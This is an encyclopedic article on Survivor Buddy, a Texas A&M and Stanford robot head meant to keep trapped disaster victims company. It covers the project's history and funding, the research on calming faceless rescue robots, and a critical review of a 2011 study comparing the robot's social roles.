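# Survivor Buddy: a robot to keep trapped disaster victims company

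## From finding victims to keeping them company, 2001 to 2010

Survivor Buddy was a robot head with a touchscreen for a face, plus speakers and a microphone. Its designers meant to mount it on a rescue robot that would go into a collapsed building or mine and stay with a trapped person during the hours between discovery and release. The person could use it to talk to doctors and relatives, watch television or choose music. A team from Texas A&M University and Stanford University had a first version working by 2009 and a second in 2010.

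Computer scientist Robin Murphy led the project. She began working on rescue robots in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing and the Kobe earthquake, when people who built small robots mostly hoped to send them to Mars. She continued this work at the University of South Florida before moving to Texas A&M in 2008. Her partner on the project was Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor who studied how people respond socially to technology. Cindy Bethel, Murphy's doctoral student until 2009, contributed research on how a robot with no face can appear to show feeling.

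### Small robots at the World Trade Center

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue was on 11 September 2001. The Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), founded about ten days earlier by a former student of Murphy's, had people and robots in New York within hours. Murphy reported in *Trial by Fire* (2004) that rescue teams called the robots out eight times over the next ten days, used them on four of those shifts and searched eight voids. They most often chose a tracked vehicle about the size of a shoebox (17 by 32 by 6 cm), built for inspecting pipes and air ducts. It weighed 4.5 kg and was powered through a cable. A person steered every robot by remote control.

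Which robots went in depended on their size. Most of the openings in the rubble were less than a metre wide, too tight for a rescuer or a dog, and some were still on fire. A camera on a pole could see about 2 m into these openings, while the robots routinely went 5 to 20 m. Rescue teams rode to the site on commercial buses, so they left behind any robot that did not fit in the luggage bay or on a seat. From the bus, operators carried the robots in backpacks and climbed over the rubble to reach each void.

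The robots found about ten sets of human remains, according to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They found nobody alive. Murphy had driven up from Florida with three graduate students in a van full of robots and batteries. On the way, they realised that they had discussed for years how to find survivors but had no idea what to do next. Texas A&M's November 2010 profile *Robin Murphy* quotes her as asking, "What would we do if we found one?" and traces Survivor Buddy to that drive.

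### Four to ten hours

At the World Trade Center, a robot spent an average of 6 minutes and 44 seconds in a void, but getting a person out takes far longer. Murphy usually said that rescuers needed four to ten hours to physically reach a survivor deep in rubble, and AAAI quotes her as saying that freeing one pinned survivor takes, on average, ten rescuers about ten hours. The work is slow partly because moving the wrong slab can bring down the rest, and partly for medical reasons. *Professor Robin Murphy*, a recent interview by Donaldson, gives Murphy's account of crush syndrome, in which suddenly removing pressure from a trapped body causes shock and kidney failure unless the patient gets the right drugs at the right time.

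The wait for rescue can last much longer than ten hours. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, Costa Rican rescuers made contact with a security guard in a collapsed basement on a Sunday, and rescue teams brought him out early that Thursday. According to ABC7's *Venezuelan security guard pulled alive from building basement* (2026), rescuers kept in constant touch with him through a telescopic camera and passed him water and liquid food down a narrow shaft. A Chilean firefighter, María Paz Campos, talked him through the whole operation. A video from the last hours shows him drawing, apparently to pass the time.

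That is nearly the job Murphy had in mind for Survivor Buddy, and a person with a camera on a pole did it well. The case for a robot therefore depends on people such a camera cannot reach. In Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used* (2021), Murphy said that search cameras reach only about 18 feet (5.5 m), whereas ground robots have gone more than 60 feet (18 m) into rubble.

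"To date rescue robots have not encountered a survivor," Murphy wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Emergency Informatics and the Survivor Buddy Project*. The abstract is undated, but it gives her post at Texas A&M and describes the head as under construction, which places it in 2008 or 2009. In the July 2021 Robohub interview, she said that still no search and rescue team anywhere had found anyone alive with a ground robot. After the 2026 earthquakes, roboticists from Carnegie Mellon University took snake-shaped robots to Venezuela to join the search, as Gouin-Peyrot reported in *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants* (2026). It is unclear whether they reached anyone alive, so Murphy's 2021 statement is still the most recent definite one.

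The project was therefore preparing for an encounter between a robot and a trapped victim, which had never happened. Murphy had worked with medical responders since 2002 on what they would need to look after a victim remotely. To understand the victim's perspective, she drew on colleagues who had taken turns lying in the rubble and found the robots frightening, and on the experience of people whom rescuers had reached by other means.

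### The miners' music

The most useful of those cases came from Australia in 2006 and did not involve a robot. Two trapped miners, already in contact with their rescuers, asked for MP3 players with a Foo Fighters album on them. Murphy was struck that the men had company and wanted something else. "These miners got tired of talking to responders on the other side," she said in Cimons (2011), *Robots to the rescue*, an article for the National Science Foundation that misdates the accident to 2005.

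The miners' request suggested a machine that offered survivors a choice of activities, beyond the voice contact a radio link would have provided. Murphy made that choice one of the project's two stated purposes. Survivors should be able to "take some control over the situation" and find a soothing activity while they wait. She compared it to having an MRI scan, where the staff offer a choice of music to keep the patient comfortable and prevent boredom. Choosing whom to call or what to watch is one of the few decisions left to someone pinned under concrete, who cannot move or speed up the rescue.

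Rescuers may also need a trapped person to follow instructions for hours. Murphy told Cimons that a person stuck for ten hours with a robot that scares or annoys them might start disregarding its instructions.

The other stated purpose was to let responders "support and influence the state of mind of the victim". Murphy's example was therapeutic music with a beat designed to regulate heartbeat or breathing. The two aims can conflict more than the abstract of her talk suggests, since a doctor might want slow music for a patient who wants the Foo Fighters, and Murphy did not say who should choose. Neither aim was based on measurements from real entrapments. When Microsoft asked her about the project in 2008, she introduced her evidence on music with the words "We hear that".

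### Computers as Social Actors

Nass brought laboratory findings to the project. He and several colleagues developed the idea, called Computers as Social Actors, that people automatically apply human social rules to machines, even when they know that machines have no feelings.

His best-known demonstration, from 1993, showed people being polite to computers. Participants worked with a computer, and then either that computer or a different one asked them how the first had performed. They answered more favourably when the computer they had worked with asked, much as most of us are kinder about a colleague's work to the colleague's face. The participants were Stanford graduate students in a technical field, and afterwards they insisted that they would never give different answers to different computers, even though they had just done so.

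Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2010), in *Survivor Buddy and SciGirls*, cite other experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, felt moral obligations toward them and preferred one whose "personality" resembled their own. Nass also liked to illustrate the importance of choosing a voice with an anecdote about an early BMW navigation system that had a female one. He said the company recalled it because German men would not take directions from a woman.

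If students at a desk are polite to a plain computer, then someone trapped alone in the dark with a talking rescue robot will probably treat it as some sort of companion, whether or not its designers considered how it should behave toward people. This is a large extrapolation, though, because Nass's participants were healthy and free to leave. Murphy argued that pain and fear would make the reactions stronger, which is plausible, but nobody could test it on people who were really trapped.

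The team called the trapped person the "dependent", because for hours the robot would be that person's connection to the outside world. The "controllers" were the doctors, structural engineers and rescue officials who spoke or acted through the robot. Several controllers would take turns, and the researchers feared that the dependent would become confused and distrustful if the robot's manner changed with each one. They wanted its manner to stay consistent, and proposed a role for it, the "social medium", that they would test in 2011.

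### Who paid and who did what

Murphy and Nass had been working together since 2007, according to CRASAR's *Chile Mine Disaster, Trapped Victims, and Survivor Buddy* (2010). That October, Microsoft Research invited proposals under the title "Robots Among Us" and received 74 from 24 countries. In May 2008, Microsoft (2008) announced eight winners, who were to share a little over $500,000. One was "Survivor Buddy: A Web-Enabled Robot as a Social Medium for Trapped Victims". Some reports gave Murphy the whole sum. The announcement has no breakdown, but an equal split would have been about $63,000 each. Her share was to fund two graduate students, one at Stanford and one in Florida, and two robot heads that the team would keep on call for a disaster.

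The larger share of the funding came from the National Science Foundation, the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. The grants database Grantome lists an award of $841,243, running from July 2009 to June 2013, to the Texas Engineering Experiment Station, the research agency that handles such grants for Texas A&M. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, a stimulus law, funded the award. Cimons puts the total for the two universities at $1.2 million, which would leave roughly $360,000 for Stanford.

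According to the grant's abstract, Nass was to contribute his knowledge of voice and mannerisms, and Murphy her research on expressive movement in robots that do not look human. Early experiments would take place in Nass's laboratory at Stanford. More realistic ones would follow at Disaster City, a 52-acre training ground in Texas with full-scale collapsed buildings. There the team planned to use scripts for treating an injured person, which it had developed with doctors and rescue professionals.

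The 2010 paper that introduced the head has twelve authors, including Murphy, Nass, his student Victoria Groom and three electrical engineers from Texas A&M. Bethel is not one of them, but the paper cites her 2009 work as evidence that victims will respond socially to a rescue robot. She later co-authored the papers of November 2010 and 2011.

### The head

Murphy's team designed the head as an attachment that could fit on any ordinary rescue robot. Its face was a small touchscreen monitor, a Mimo 740, on a neck with four degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The head could turn from side to side, nod, lean toward one shoulder and slide along a line. The engineers matched its range and speed of movement to those of a human head. A Pixar animator volunteered to help design the movements.

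A survivor could use the robot's screen, camera and microphone to hold a video call with responders or family. They could also watch live television, news or films, and do almost anything else a web browser allowed. Much of this was ordinary consumer technology by 2009, but mounting it on a moving neck was unusual. The neck let the screen turn toward the survivor and seem to pay attention to them. The team soon had a chance to see how people responded to the robot, when four schoolgirls programmed the head's gestures for a television programme.

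*Popular Science* put the first version on its list of the best innovations of 2009. By September 2010 the team had finished a second version, which CRASAR called "much lighter, more agile". Weight and bulk mattered because the device was to ride on a small robot. The robots that had worked well in New York had the advantage of being only about 6 cm tall, and adding a screen on a neck loses some of it.

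### Chile, and the record of use

In August 2010 a mine collapse in Chile left 33 men unaccounted for, and CRASAR was soon in touch with people there about a robot to search for them. The obstacle was the borehole, which had an inner diameter of only about 3.5 inches (9 cm). Three years earlier, at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah, Murphy's group had worked with a hole of nearly 9 inches (23 cm). That was still the smallest hole that could fit a waterproof robot able to keep working after landing in the mud from the drilling. While CRASAR was looking for a narrower robot, rescuers found the miners alive.

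A search robot was no longer needed, but the miners now faced a wait far longer than Murphy's ten hours. CRASAR presented this wait as exactly the problem that Survivor Buddy addressed. It did not offer to send the head, because a robot would have had to carry it down the hole, and no suitable robot could enter. Murphy asked to come and observe how trapped people react, and hoped that some of what she and Nass had learned might help.

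There is no known record that anyone ever used Survivor Buddy in a disaster. Cimons wrote in March 2011 that it had not yet been used in one. Microsoft's 2008 announcement says that "prototypes" had been used after a garage collapse in Florida in December 2007 and as far back as the 1995 mudslides at La Conchita, California. Those can only have been earlier rescue robots, if they were robots at all, because the grant to build the head was new in 2008 and Murphy told Cimons that rescue robots were not ready for the field until 1999. In CRASAR's *The Legacy of 9/11 for Disaster Robotics* (2016), Murphy counted 49 disasters since 2001 in which people had used robots, 24 of them with ground robots. Most of those 24 involved the same models as in 2001, and Survivor Buddy is not among the machines she names.

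By 2021 she was describing conversation with survivors through a ground robot as possible "in theory". She blamed the lack of progress on cost. A ground robot for rubble cost $50,000 to $150,000, compared with as little as $1,000 for a drone. Building collapses are rare, so few fire departments could justify the expense.

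## How a robot without a face can seem calming, 2006 to 2010

The ordinary rescue robots meant to carry the Survivor Buddy head have no faces. Engineers build them low and plain to fit through gaps, which leaves little room for eyes and a mouth. In *Survey of Non-facial/Non-verbal Affective Expressions for Appearance-Constrained Robots*, Bethel and Murphy (2008) called robots "appearance-constrained" if they are shaped for their job and have no expressive face. Many police and military robots are too.

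People often look at a stranger's face to judge whether the stranger means them harm. Someone pinned in the dark as a robot's lamp and lens approach along the floor has no face to read and cannot back away. *Using Affect as a Communication Modality to Improve Human-Robot Communication* (Akgun, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier survey by Murphy's group of 28 doctors and therapists who had operated rescue robots to interact with victims. Murphy's group argued that the robots needed social abilities to comfort a victim until help arrived, and that these abilities might make the robots less "creepy".

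A robot with a loudspeaker can talk, of course, but an injury can leave a person unable to follow speech. Bethel and Murphy therefore looked for signals that work without words, to use alongside speech. They settled on five means of affective expression, that is, of appearing to show an emotion or attitude:

- body movement, such as how fast and how smoothly the robot drives
- posture, for a robot that can raise or lower its body
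- orientation, or which way the robot faces
- colour, from lights on the robot
- sound, which here means tones and music

Most of this needs only software, so a fire department could make a robot it already owned behave more gently.

### One approach to a victim

Which of the five means will work depends on how far away the robot is. Bethel and Murphy took their distances from research on how close people come to one another. The intimate zone runs from contact to 0.46 m (1.5 feet), the personal zone to 1.22 m (4 feet) and the social zone to 3.66 m (12 feet). The public zone beyond that matters less here because a robot assessing a victim works within about three metres.

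Bethel and Murphy (2007), in *Non-facial/non-verbal methods of affective expression*, sent a small tracked robot around a victim to see what such a visit looks like from the ground. The robot followed a path from an earlier study in which medical staff had used a robot to examine a patient remotely. They recorded the victim's view of the robot at seven points along the path.

When the robot is three metres away, the victim can see all of it, so its movement, posture and orientation can all convey a message. A slow, steady approach looks different from a series of lurches. Tones and music are a poor choice at this range because the noise of a disaster site may drown them out. At about a metre, in the personal zone, the victim can hear them and still see most of the robot, so it can use all five means of expression.

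When the robot is within half a metre, someone lying down may see only a camera housing or the end of a track. The robot's posture is hard to read from there, and a sudden movement is more likely to startle. Lights and quiet sounds still work. The robot has to come this close for much of its medical work, such as looking at a wound, so it cannot always stay farther away.

The views from the path support matching the means of expression to the distance, but they show only what a victim could see, not how anyone felt. Bethel and Murphy left three questions open, about which motions people would accept and how the surroundings affect the impression a robot makes. Rubble can rule out some of the five means, since a robot wedged in a narrow gap, for example, cannot turn to face anyone.

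### 128 people in the dark

Bethel tested the guidelines for her doctorate, which she completed in 2009. She had 128 participants meet robots in the dark, in a realistic mock-up of a confined space at a disaster site.

She used two robots that do not look human. Akgun and colleagues identify them as an iRobot Packbot Scout and an Inuktun Extreme-VGTV, both search-and-rescue models. Each could run in a standard mode or in an "emotive" mode that followed the guidelines. In *Non-facial and non-verbal affective expression in appearance-constrained robots*, Bethel, Bringes and Murphy (2009) asked whether people would find the encounter more positive and more calming in the emotive mode.

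Bethel measured participants' responses in four ways: participants rated their own feelings, sensors recorded their bodies' responses, observers noted their behaviour, and interviewers questioned them afterwards. Each method has a weakness that another can make up for. A racing pulse, for instance, may mean fear or delight, and politeness may skew self-ratings, as Nass had found when people judged computers. Participants rated their feelings using the Self-Assessment Manikin, a set of cartoon figures on which people mark how pleasant their feelings are and how stirred up they are. Bethel checked that those two scales were suitable for research on robots.

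Participants were calmer with robots in the emotive mode. Bethel, Salomon and Murphy (2009) reported this in *Preliminary results* at a conference in March 2009, and Bethel's completed dissertation reached the same conclusion. Both abstracts give the direction of the effect but not its size, and neither breaks the result down by type of measurement. With 128 people, even a modest difference can be statistically reliable, so "calmer" could mean much calmer or only slightly calmer. The experiment also compared whole modes, so it could not show whether, for example, the lights produced most of the effect and the posture none.

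Her other main finding was that people judged later robots against the first one they met. The order of the robots therefore affects the results of an experiment, and it may matter more in a real rescue. The first robot to reach a survivor is likely to be a search robot driven by someone in a hurry. If a gentler robot arrived an hour later, the survivor would already have decided what robots are like. If so, the search robot should have the calming behaviour too, which is feasible because the behaviour is mostly software.

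### Later evidence on calm

As of 2022, thirteen years after the first studies of this kind, Akgun and colleagues knew of no other study that had tried affective expression on rescue robots. By then, it would have been reasonable to expect several repetitions of Bethel's experiment.

Their own three online studies had 112, 223 and 151 participants and dealt with a different audience. In the first, people matched ten common rescue situations to eleven expressions, such as fear, calm and boredom. The researchers worded each situation both as a conversational remark and as a status report, to see whether the wording changed the match. The second study tried a more flexible way of matching, based on a theory that scores words by how good, powerful and active they seem. For the third, the team gave a faceless outdoor robot coloured lights to display the emotions. The team then tested whether the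 lights helped participants, who played rescue workers, understand what was happening when other channels, such as text, failed.

Akgun and colleagues concluded that the emotional signals were effective in these simulations. This is encouraging for rescue teams trying to follow what their robot has found, but it is not evidence of how victims would react. A display of fear might help a rescuer quickly recognise that the robot has met danger. The same display could badly frighten a trapped person half a metre away. A robot that serves both rescuers and victims would need to show them different signals, or show alarm signals only on the operator's screen.

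Experiments with other kinds of robot come closer to Bethel's question. *Safe Spot* (2024) compared a dominant and a submissive manner in Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as people walked toward it or across its path. People rated the submissive version safer but moved around both versions in the same way. Bethel's four methods could have caught this kind of disagreement between measures. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), participants who worked close to a robot felt safer when they found it calmer and more predictable, although the correlation doesn't show which feeling came first. Participants' sense of safety stayed about the same with repeated exposure, although the researchers had expected it to increase. The lack of change fits Bethel's finding that early impressions persist.

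A robot can also be expressive without being reassuring. *ExpressMM* (2026) describes a live demonstration of a mobile robot with an arm. The audience found the robot's actions and intentions easy to understand, but their ratings of comfort and safety were largely neutral, and they had reservations about trusting it to hold objects safely.

The wider literature does little to fill the gap. *Recognition of emotions and non-verbal communication characteristics in human-robot interactions*, a systematic review published in January 2026 by Őrsi, Korondi and colleagues, found only seven studies that met its criteria. Each had between 16 and 84 participants. Most participants were young, many were students, and only two of the studies involved a real two-way exchange with a robot. The review excluded conference papers and dissertations, which ruled out Bethel's 2009 reports. Her experiment was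 larger than any of the seven and put people in the same dark space as the robot. It remains the best direct evidence that a faceless rescue robot can calm someone, and it needs to be replicated.

### Four girls and a rigged game

The Survivor Buddy head changed the problem, because it had a screen for a face but moved like a human head. Before the team formally tested it, four middle-school girls ran an informal experiment on it for *SciGirls*, a science series on American public television. Murphy and colleagues described the results in their 2010 paper and said that the experiment was neither statistically significant nor rigorously controlled.

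The girls considered four things to vary and chose personality. They programmed the head with gestures for "yes", "no", surprise and sadness, each in an extroverted and an introverted version. They also gave it two voices. The extroverted one was higher and faster and varied more.

| Gesture | Extroverted version | Introverted version |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50° each way | a slide of 7 cm each way, with no rotation |
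| No | 90° each way | 60° each way |
| Surprise | 60° one way | 30° one way |
| Sadness | two variants: rotations of 20° and 45°, or of 60° and 20°, each with a 7 cm slide | one rotation of 15° with a 4.6 cm slide |

The girls' friends then played tic-tac-toe against the robot. The girls had rigged the game so that everyone had the same experience and nobody would like the robot better for having beaten it. People operated the robot, choosing its gestures from a menu of buttons, and one girl selected its remarks on a laptop. Afterwards, each friend went to a separate room and rated the robot on six descriptive words, using a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

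The two versions differed most on "reserved" and "outgoing", so the friends had apparently noticed the personalities. They seemed to prefer the extroverted robot whatever their own temperament, which the girls had rated beforehand. In Nass's earlier work, by contrast, participants liked a computer whose personality resembled theirs. The averages from one afternoon's filming are no reason to doubt his finding. A lively robot may also suit a game of tic-tac-toe better than a collapsed basement, where a head swinging 90 degrees to each side would be alarming and might hit something.

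Murphy and colleagues valued the exercise mainly for three questions it raised about the design of the head.

### How few movements are enough?

The girls used some of the head's four degrees of freedom more than others. If fewer could express enough, engineers could leave out a motor and save weight and money. However, the gestures reflect what four designers liked, and nobody tested whether the friends could tell sadness from surprise.

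Later researchers have tested this on other simple robots. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (2026) used Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot. People recognised some of its emotions better than others, but its expressions changed how warm and sociable it seemed even when people could not name the intended emotion. Őrsi and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a teddy-bear robot with only simple head and arm movements. Viewers could recognise its emotions when the gestures were distinctive enough, and the context made a large difference.

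*Optimizing Multimodal Emotion Expression for an Appearance-Constrained Robot* (Koppers, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, used the mBot, a small educational robot with no head to move. The robot had to express joy, sadness, anger and fear through driving, light and sound. Koppers had dropped surprise, one of the girls' four gestures, because it was hard to make recognisable. Online viewers identified three of the four remaining emotions more often than chance would predict. Their wrong answers tended to stay within the same broad group, positive or negative.

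A robot with few or no joints therefore seems able to convey a general mood. That may be most of what a rescue robot has to do, since a trapped person needs to sense that the machine is gentle but doesn't need to tell relief from contentment. The experiments probably overstate slightly how well the robots convey emotion, because choosing from a list of emotions is easier than noticing one unprompted. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) has a better procedure for judging a robot arm's movements, in which viewers first describe what they see in their own words and then get a list that includes "none".

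Anger was the clearest emotion in Koppers's results, and viewers recognised it even without sound. If a cheap wheeled robot can so easily be made to look angry, an ordinary one may sometimes look angry by accident. *Inferring Operator Emotions from a Motion-Controlled Robotic Arm* (2025) reports that an operator's emotions show in the movements of the arm they control, so a tired or frightened rescuer could also pass that state on to the victim through the robot. The buttons on the Survivor Buddy head offered some protection against this, because a nod chosen from a menu is the same whoever presses the button.

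### Voice against motion

The second question came from the robot's webcam. The robot's loudspeakers were set apart from its head, and in one session the voice came from almost 90 degrees to the side. Most of the friends looked at the head anyway, even while it was still, except in the first group, who could see the girls.

Murphy and colleagues wondered whether voice might matter more than movement in some situations. If so, a loudspeaker would be a cheaper way than a moving neck to give existing robots a consistent manner. The webcam footage is weak evidence that voice matters more. It suggests that the friends treated the head as the speaker, but a fair comparison would have required them to meet both a silent moving head and a talking motionless one. The extroverted and introverted robots differed in both voice and gesture, so the questionnaires cannot separate the effects of the two.

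In Koppers's experiment, one group watched the mBot with sound and another without. Sound made fear and anger easier to recognise, and joy and anger more intense. These were sound effects, though, and a human voice conveys far more. Akgun and colleagues point out that rescue scenes are often too noisy to rely on voice, but they had rescue workers in mind. A victim beside the robot could hear it better, except during drilling. Victims who cannot hear or follow speech still need the lights and the movement. The project's next experiment, in 2011, kept to speech and varied what the robot said.

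### Is a human neck the right model?

Copying the human head gave the engineers a clear specification, but Murphy and colleagues asked whether doing so was sufficient "or even desirable", since nobody knew what range and speed of movement would work best.

A robot without a face can also communicate the way a dog does. In *Video prototyping of dog-inspired non-verbal affective communication for an appearance constrained robot*, Syrdal, Koay and colleagues showed people a video of a Pioneer, a wheeled robot that looks nothing like a dog. It greeted its owner and a guest differently, using distance, body movement and the direction of its body and camera. Viewers understood the relationships from these cues, which are close to those Bethel and Murphy had listed. The method suits rescue robots, most of which can turn their body and camera but have no neck.

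In *ELEGNT* (2025), people compared expressive and functional movements in a robot shaped like a desk lamp. Many said the expressive version reminded them of a puppy or a child, and they called it engaging and harmless. Some read attention and intention even into the functional movements, so a designer cannot prevent such readings by making a robot move only when its task requires. People reacted badly when the movements did not match what they thought the robot could do. A head with humanlike gestures carries this risk, because a survivor who sees it nod may assume that it understands them.

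A screen can also display a face, an option Bethel's robots did not have. *Robots with Display Screens* compared people's reactions to a robot whose screen showed no face, a silver face or a humanlike face. People thought the robot had more of a mind and a better personality when its face was more humanlike. On Survivor Buddy, however, an artificial face would have taken up screen space needed for the faces of doctors and relatives.

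Some people who met the lamp disliked its constant movement, especially when there was no apparent reason for it, and one took the movement as a sign that the lamp was not paying attention. They were with the lamp only for the length of an experiment, but Survivor Buddy's designers had to plan for a person who might spend ten hours beside the robot. For much of that time, keeping the robot's neck still may have been more calming than any movement.

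## Whose voice should the robot have? The experiment of 2011

During a ten-hour rescue, several controllers would speak through the same robot. Suppose a doctor talks gently about breathing, and a minute later an engineer curtly orders the dependent not to touch a beam. On a telephone, the dependent would hear that the speaker had changed. If both spoke through the same synthetic voice and moving head, the robot could seem to have turned hostile for no reason.

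One remedy is to give the robot no personality, so that the dependent deals directly with the people speaking through it. Another is to give it a consistent character and let it do the talking. That might provide company, but it puts a machine between the dependent and the rescuers. Murphy and Nass hoped a third role could combine the advantages of both.

### Radio, dispatcher or advocate

Groom, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Responses to Robot Social Roles and Social Role Framing*, compared the three roles. Bethel, Murphy and Nass were among the authors. The robot's task was the same in each role, and only its wording changed:

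- The pure medium had no identity of its own and worked like a radio. Its opening line was "I am the controller of the robot that is here to help you", and "I" always meant the human controller.
- The social medium spoke as itself but openly passed on a person's words, as a dispatcher does. It began "I am a robot that is here to help you" and promised information "from my controller".
- The social actor also introduced itself as a robot that was there to help, but continued "I have information for you". It was in touch with its controllers but presented the advice as its own.

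Murphy and Nass had expected the social medium to work best. In the grant abstract on Grantome, they predicted that dependents would see it as "a loyal and helpful go-between" and as their advocate, rather than as a device for achieving the controllers' goals. They also expected its consistent character to make changes of controller less disruptive, and its openness about who was controlling it to keep the dependent in touch with other people.

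By 2011 the comparison had changed, and Groom and colleagues likened the social medium to a dispatcher and called the social actor an "advocate". The new labels fit the original prediction poorly, because a dispatcher works for the emergency service and an advocate takes the side of the person in trouble.

### Eighty-four students in imaginary rubble

Eighty-four undergraduates, half of them women, took part online for course credit, from wherever they liked. None of them encountered a physical robot. The team wanted results early enough to influence the final design, so it had built a simulation of Survivor Buddy from a training game for rescue robot operators.

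Participants first watched a two-minute television news report about a deadly tornado that had trapped people under collapsed houses. The researchers asked them to imagine that they were trapped too. Half of them then received framing, an explanation of the robot's role before they met it. The explanation appeared on the screen while a synthetic voice read it aloud, and participants could not skip it. For example, those about to meet the pure medium learned that a human controller would directly control the robot's movements, while those about to meet the social actor learned that the robot would choose its own movements, informed by the controller's suggestions. The other half went straight into the simulation. The experiment tested three roles, each with and without framing, so there were six conditions, with 14 people in each.

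The simulation showed a small, dark space with concrete walls. The robot drove up, its tracks audible on the floor, and raised a screen with moving coloured dots. It introduced itself, said that rescuers were coming and played a minute of soothing music and pictures.

Participants then made six choices between two similar video clips, such as one on daydreaming and one on breathing techniques. Each time, the robot said which clip people were usually advised to watch, then recommended the other. This let the researchers count how often participants followed the robot's advice over the usual advice. They varied which clip the robot recommended across participants, so that a preference for one clip would not be mistaken for obedience. After the clips, the robot announced that it would examine the participant for injuries.

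### Less fear or less loneliness

Afterwards, participants rated their feelings on ten-point scales. The fear score combined their ratings for feeling scared, stressed and claustrophobic, and the isolation score combined those for feeling lonely and all alone.

| Role | Fear | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Pure medium | 5.45 | 6.54 |
| Social medium | 4.77 | 7.36 |
| Social actor | 3.86 | 7.48 |

The researchers had expected the two more social roles to reduce both fear and loneliness. Instead, people who met the social actor were the least afraid but the most lonely, and the reverse was true for people who met the pure medium. Groom and colleagues concluded that a direct link to rescuers relieves loneliness better than a machine's company does.

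The social medium did not combine the advantages as the team had hoped. It left people almost as lonely as the social actor did, and their fear was not significantly lower than with the pure medium. The paper's abstract reports that the robot's social behaviour reduced fear, but the evidence is clear only for the social actor. The authors suggest that social behaviour may not be enough to reduce fear if the robot is also visibly relaying someone else's words.

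There may be a simpler reason why the pure medium frightened people more. The robot used the same synthetic voice in all three roles, so the supposed human controller sounded like a machine. A real controller on a radio link would sound like a person. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (2021), Lombard and Xu's update of Nass's theory that people treat computers as social actors, reviews evidence that human-sounding voices generally produce stronger social responses than machine-sounding ones. With a human voice, the pure medium might have reduced loneliness further and frightened people less.

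### What the explanation changed

Framing had its own effects, whichever role the robot played. People who had heard the explanation followed the robot's advice in 3.57 of the six choices on average, compared with 3.12 for those who had not. Someone picking at random would match the advice three times on average, so the robot had almost no influence without framing and swayed about half a choice out of six with it.

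Confidence in rescue rose from 7.42 to 8.30 on the ten-point scale. Groom and colleagues counted this as trust in the robot, but the questions were about whether rescuers were coming and would find the participant, and about general optimism. The explanation also gave people information about the humans controlling the robot, which could be reassuring in itself. A comparison group that heard an equally long message about something else would have helped separate the two effects.

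The explanation also determined whether people noticed the roles. On a questionnaire, they judged how far the robot seemed to act without a human operator and how far an operator seemed to speak through it.

| Role | Robot acting alone, unframed | Robot acting alone, framed | Operator behind it, unframed | Operator behind it, framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure medium | 4.61 | 4.29 | 5.57 | 6.21 |
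| Social medium | 4.25 | 3.00 | 5.50 | 6.89 |
| Social actor | 4.39 | 6.04 | 5.43 | 3.48 |

Without framing, the three roles got nearly the same ratings. This is unsurprising given Lombard and Xu's account of social cues, because the roles differed by little more than small differences in wording. Lombard and Xu class faces, gaze, gestures and human voices as primary cues, each strong enough to make people respond socially. They class language as a secondary cue, whose effect depends on the wording. For instance, a bottle labelled "drink me" may seem more social than one labelled "drink it".

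This makes the results on fear and loneliness harder to interpret, because they come from all 84 people, and half of them could barely tell the roles apart. The wording may have affected people without their noticing, as Nass's theory allows. Or most of the effect may have come from the framed half, in which case the explanation mattered more than the way the robot talked. The paper does not report fear and isolation separately for the two halves.

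Framing also affected how intelligent the robot seemed. When people knew its role in advance, the social actor's rating rose from 5.91 to 7.07, while the social medium's fell from 7.44 to 6.68. Groom and colleagues suggest that the social medium was more impressive when people did not know beforehand that it would pass on messages.

### Was the social medium an advocate?

The questionnaire did not ask whether the robot seemed loyal or on the participant's side, so the experiment could not test the project's main prediction. The closest evidence comes from the ratings of who was in charge. With framing, people saw the social medium as the least independent of the three robots, below even the pure medium. Groom and colleagues concluded that people perceived the social medium as bound to its controllers.

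That counts somewhat against the prediction, since Murphy and Nass had hoped that dependents would not see the robot as a tool of the controllers. But it does not refute the prediction, because a dispatcher who faithfully passes on a doctor's words can still care about the caller.

The experiment also did not test a change of speaker, the problem that had prompted the three roles. Each participant dealt with one controller at most, through one unchanging voice, so the results cannot show which role works best when, for example, a brusque engineer takes over from a gentle doctor.

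### How strong are the numbers?

Groom and colleagues acknowledged that their participants were all American college students in a safe place, and that a news report had made them only mildly anxious. People in real danger might want company more, or might have no patience for a talkative robot.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper's confident conclusions suggest. The paper reports each main result as significant at the usual threshold, a p-value below .05. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the roles or the framing had no effect. The paper doesn't give exact p-values, but we can calculate them from its F statistics, which compare the differences between groups with the variation within them. They are about .021 for fear, .031 for intelligence, .032 for following advice, .043 for confidence in rescue and .048 for isolation.

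Testing five outcomes makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a strict and standard remedy, divides the significance threshold of .05 by the number of outcomes. None of the five results meets the corrected threshold of .01. Some of the effects may still be real, but 84 people were too few to establish them.

The paper's F values also seem too high for its published averages and standard deviations. With 28 people in each role, those figures give an F of about 1.7 for isolation, where the paper reports 3.15, and about 2.8 for fear, where it reports 4.04. Neither of the lower values would reach even the .05 threshold. The F values for following advice and for intelligence also come out lower than published, and only the one for confidence in rescue roughly matches. The original analysis examined role and framing together, which can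 raise F, but the framing effects would have to be far larger than any the paper reports to close the gaps for fear and isolation. A misprint might explain the mismatch, and the raw data would show whether it does.

The 1.59-point difference in fear between the pure medium and the social actor is still the largest on any of the five outcomes, and it is worth trying to replicate. The isolation result is less certain, although later work gives it some support.

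### Advice to switch roles

Groom and colleagues advised designers to build a robot that could change roles as needed. If rescuers feared a second collapse and had to give complicated instructions, the robot should act as a pure medium. If the dependent might be going into shock, or the rescuers had little to coordinate, it should be a social actor. They saw less use for the social medium, but suggested it when nobody could explain the robot in advance and it needed to seem intelligent, or when designers wanted people to see it as having little autonomy.

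This advice goes well beyond the evidence, because each participant met the robot in only one role. Following it could also cause the confusion that the project set out to prevent, because the robot might use "I" to refer to itself and, an hour later, to a doctor.

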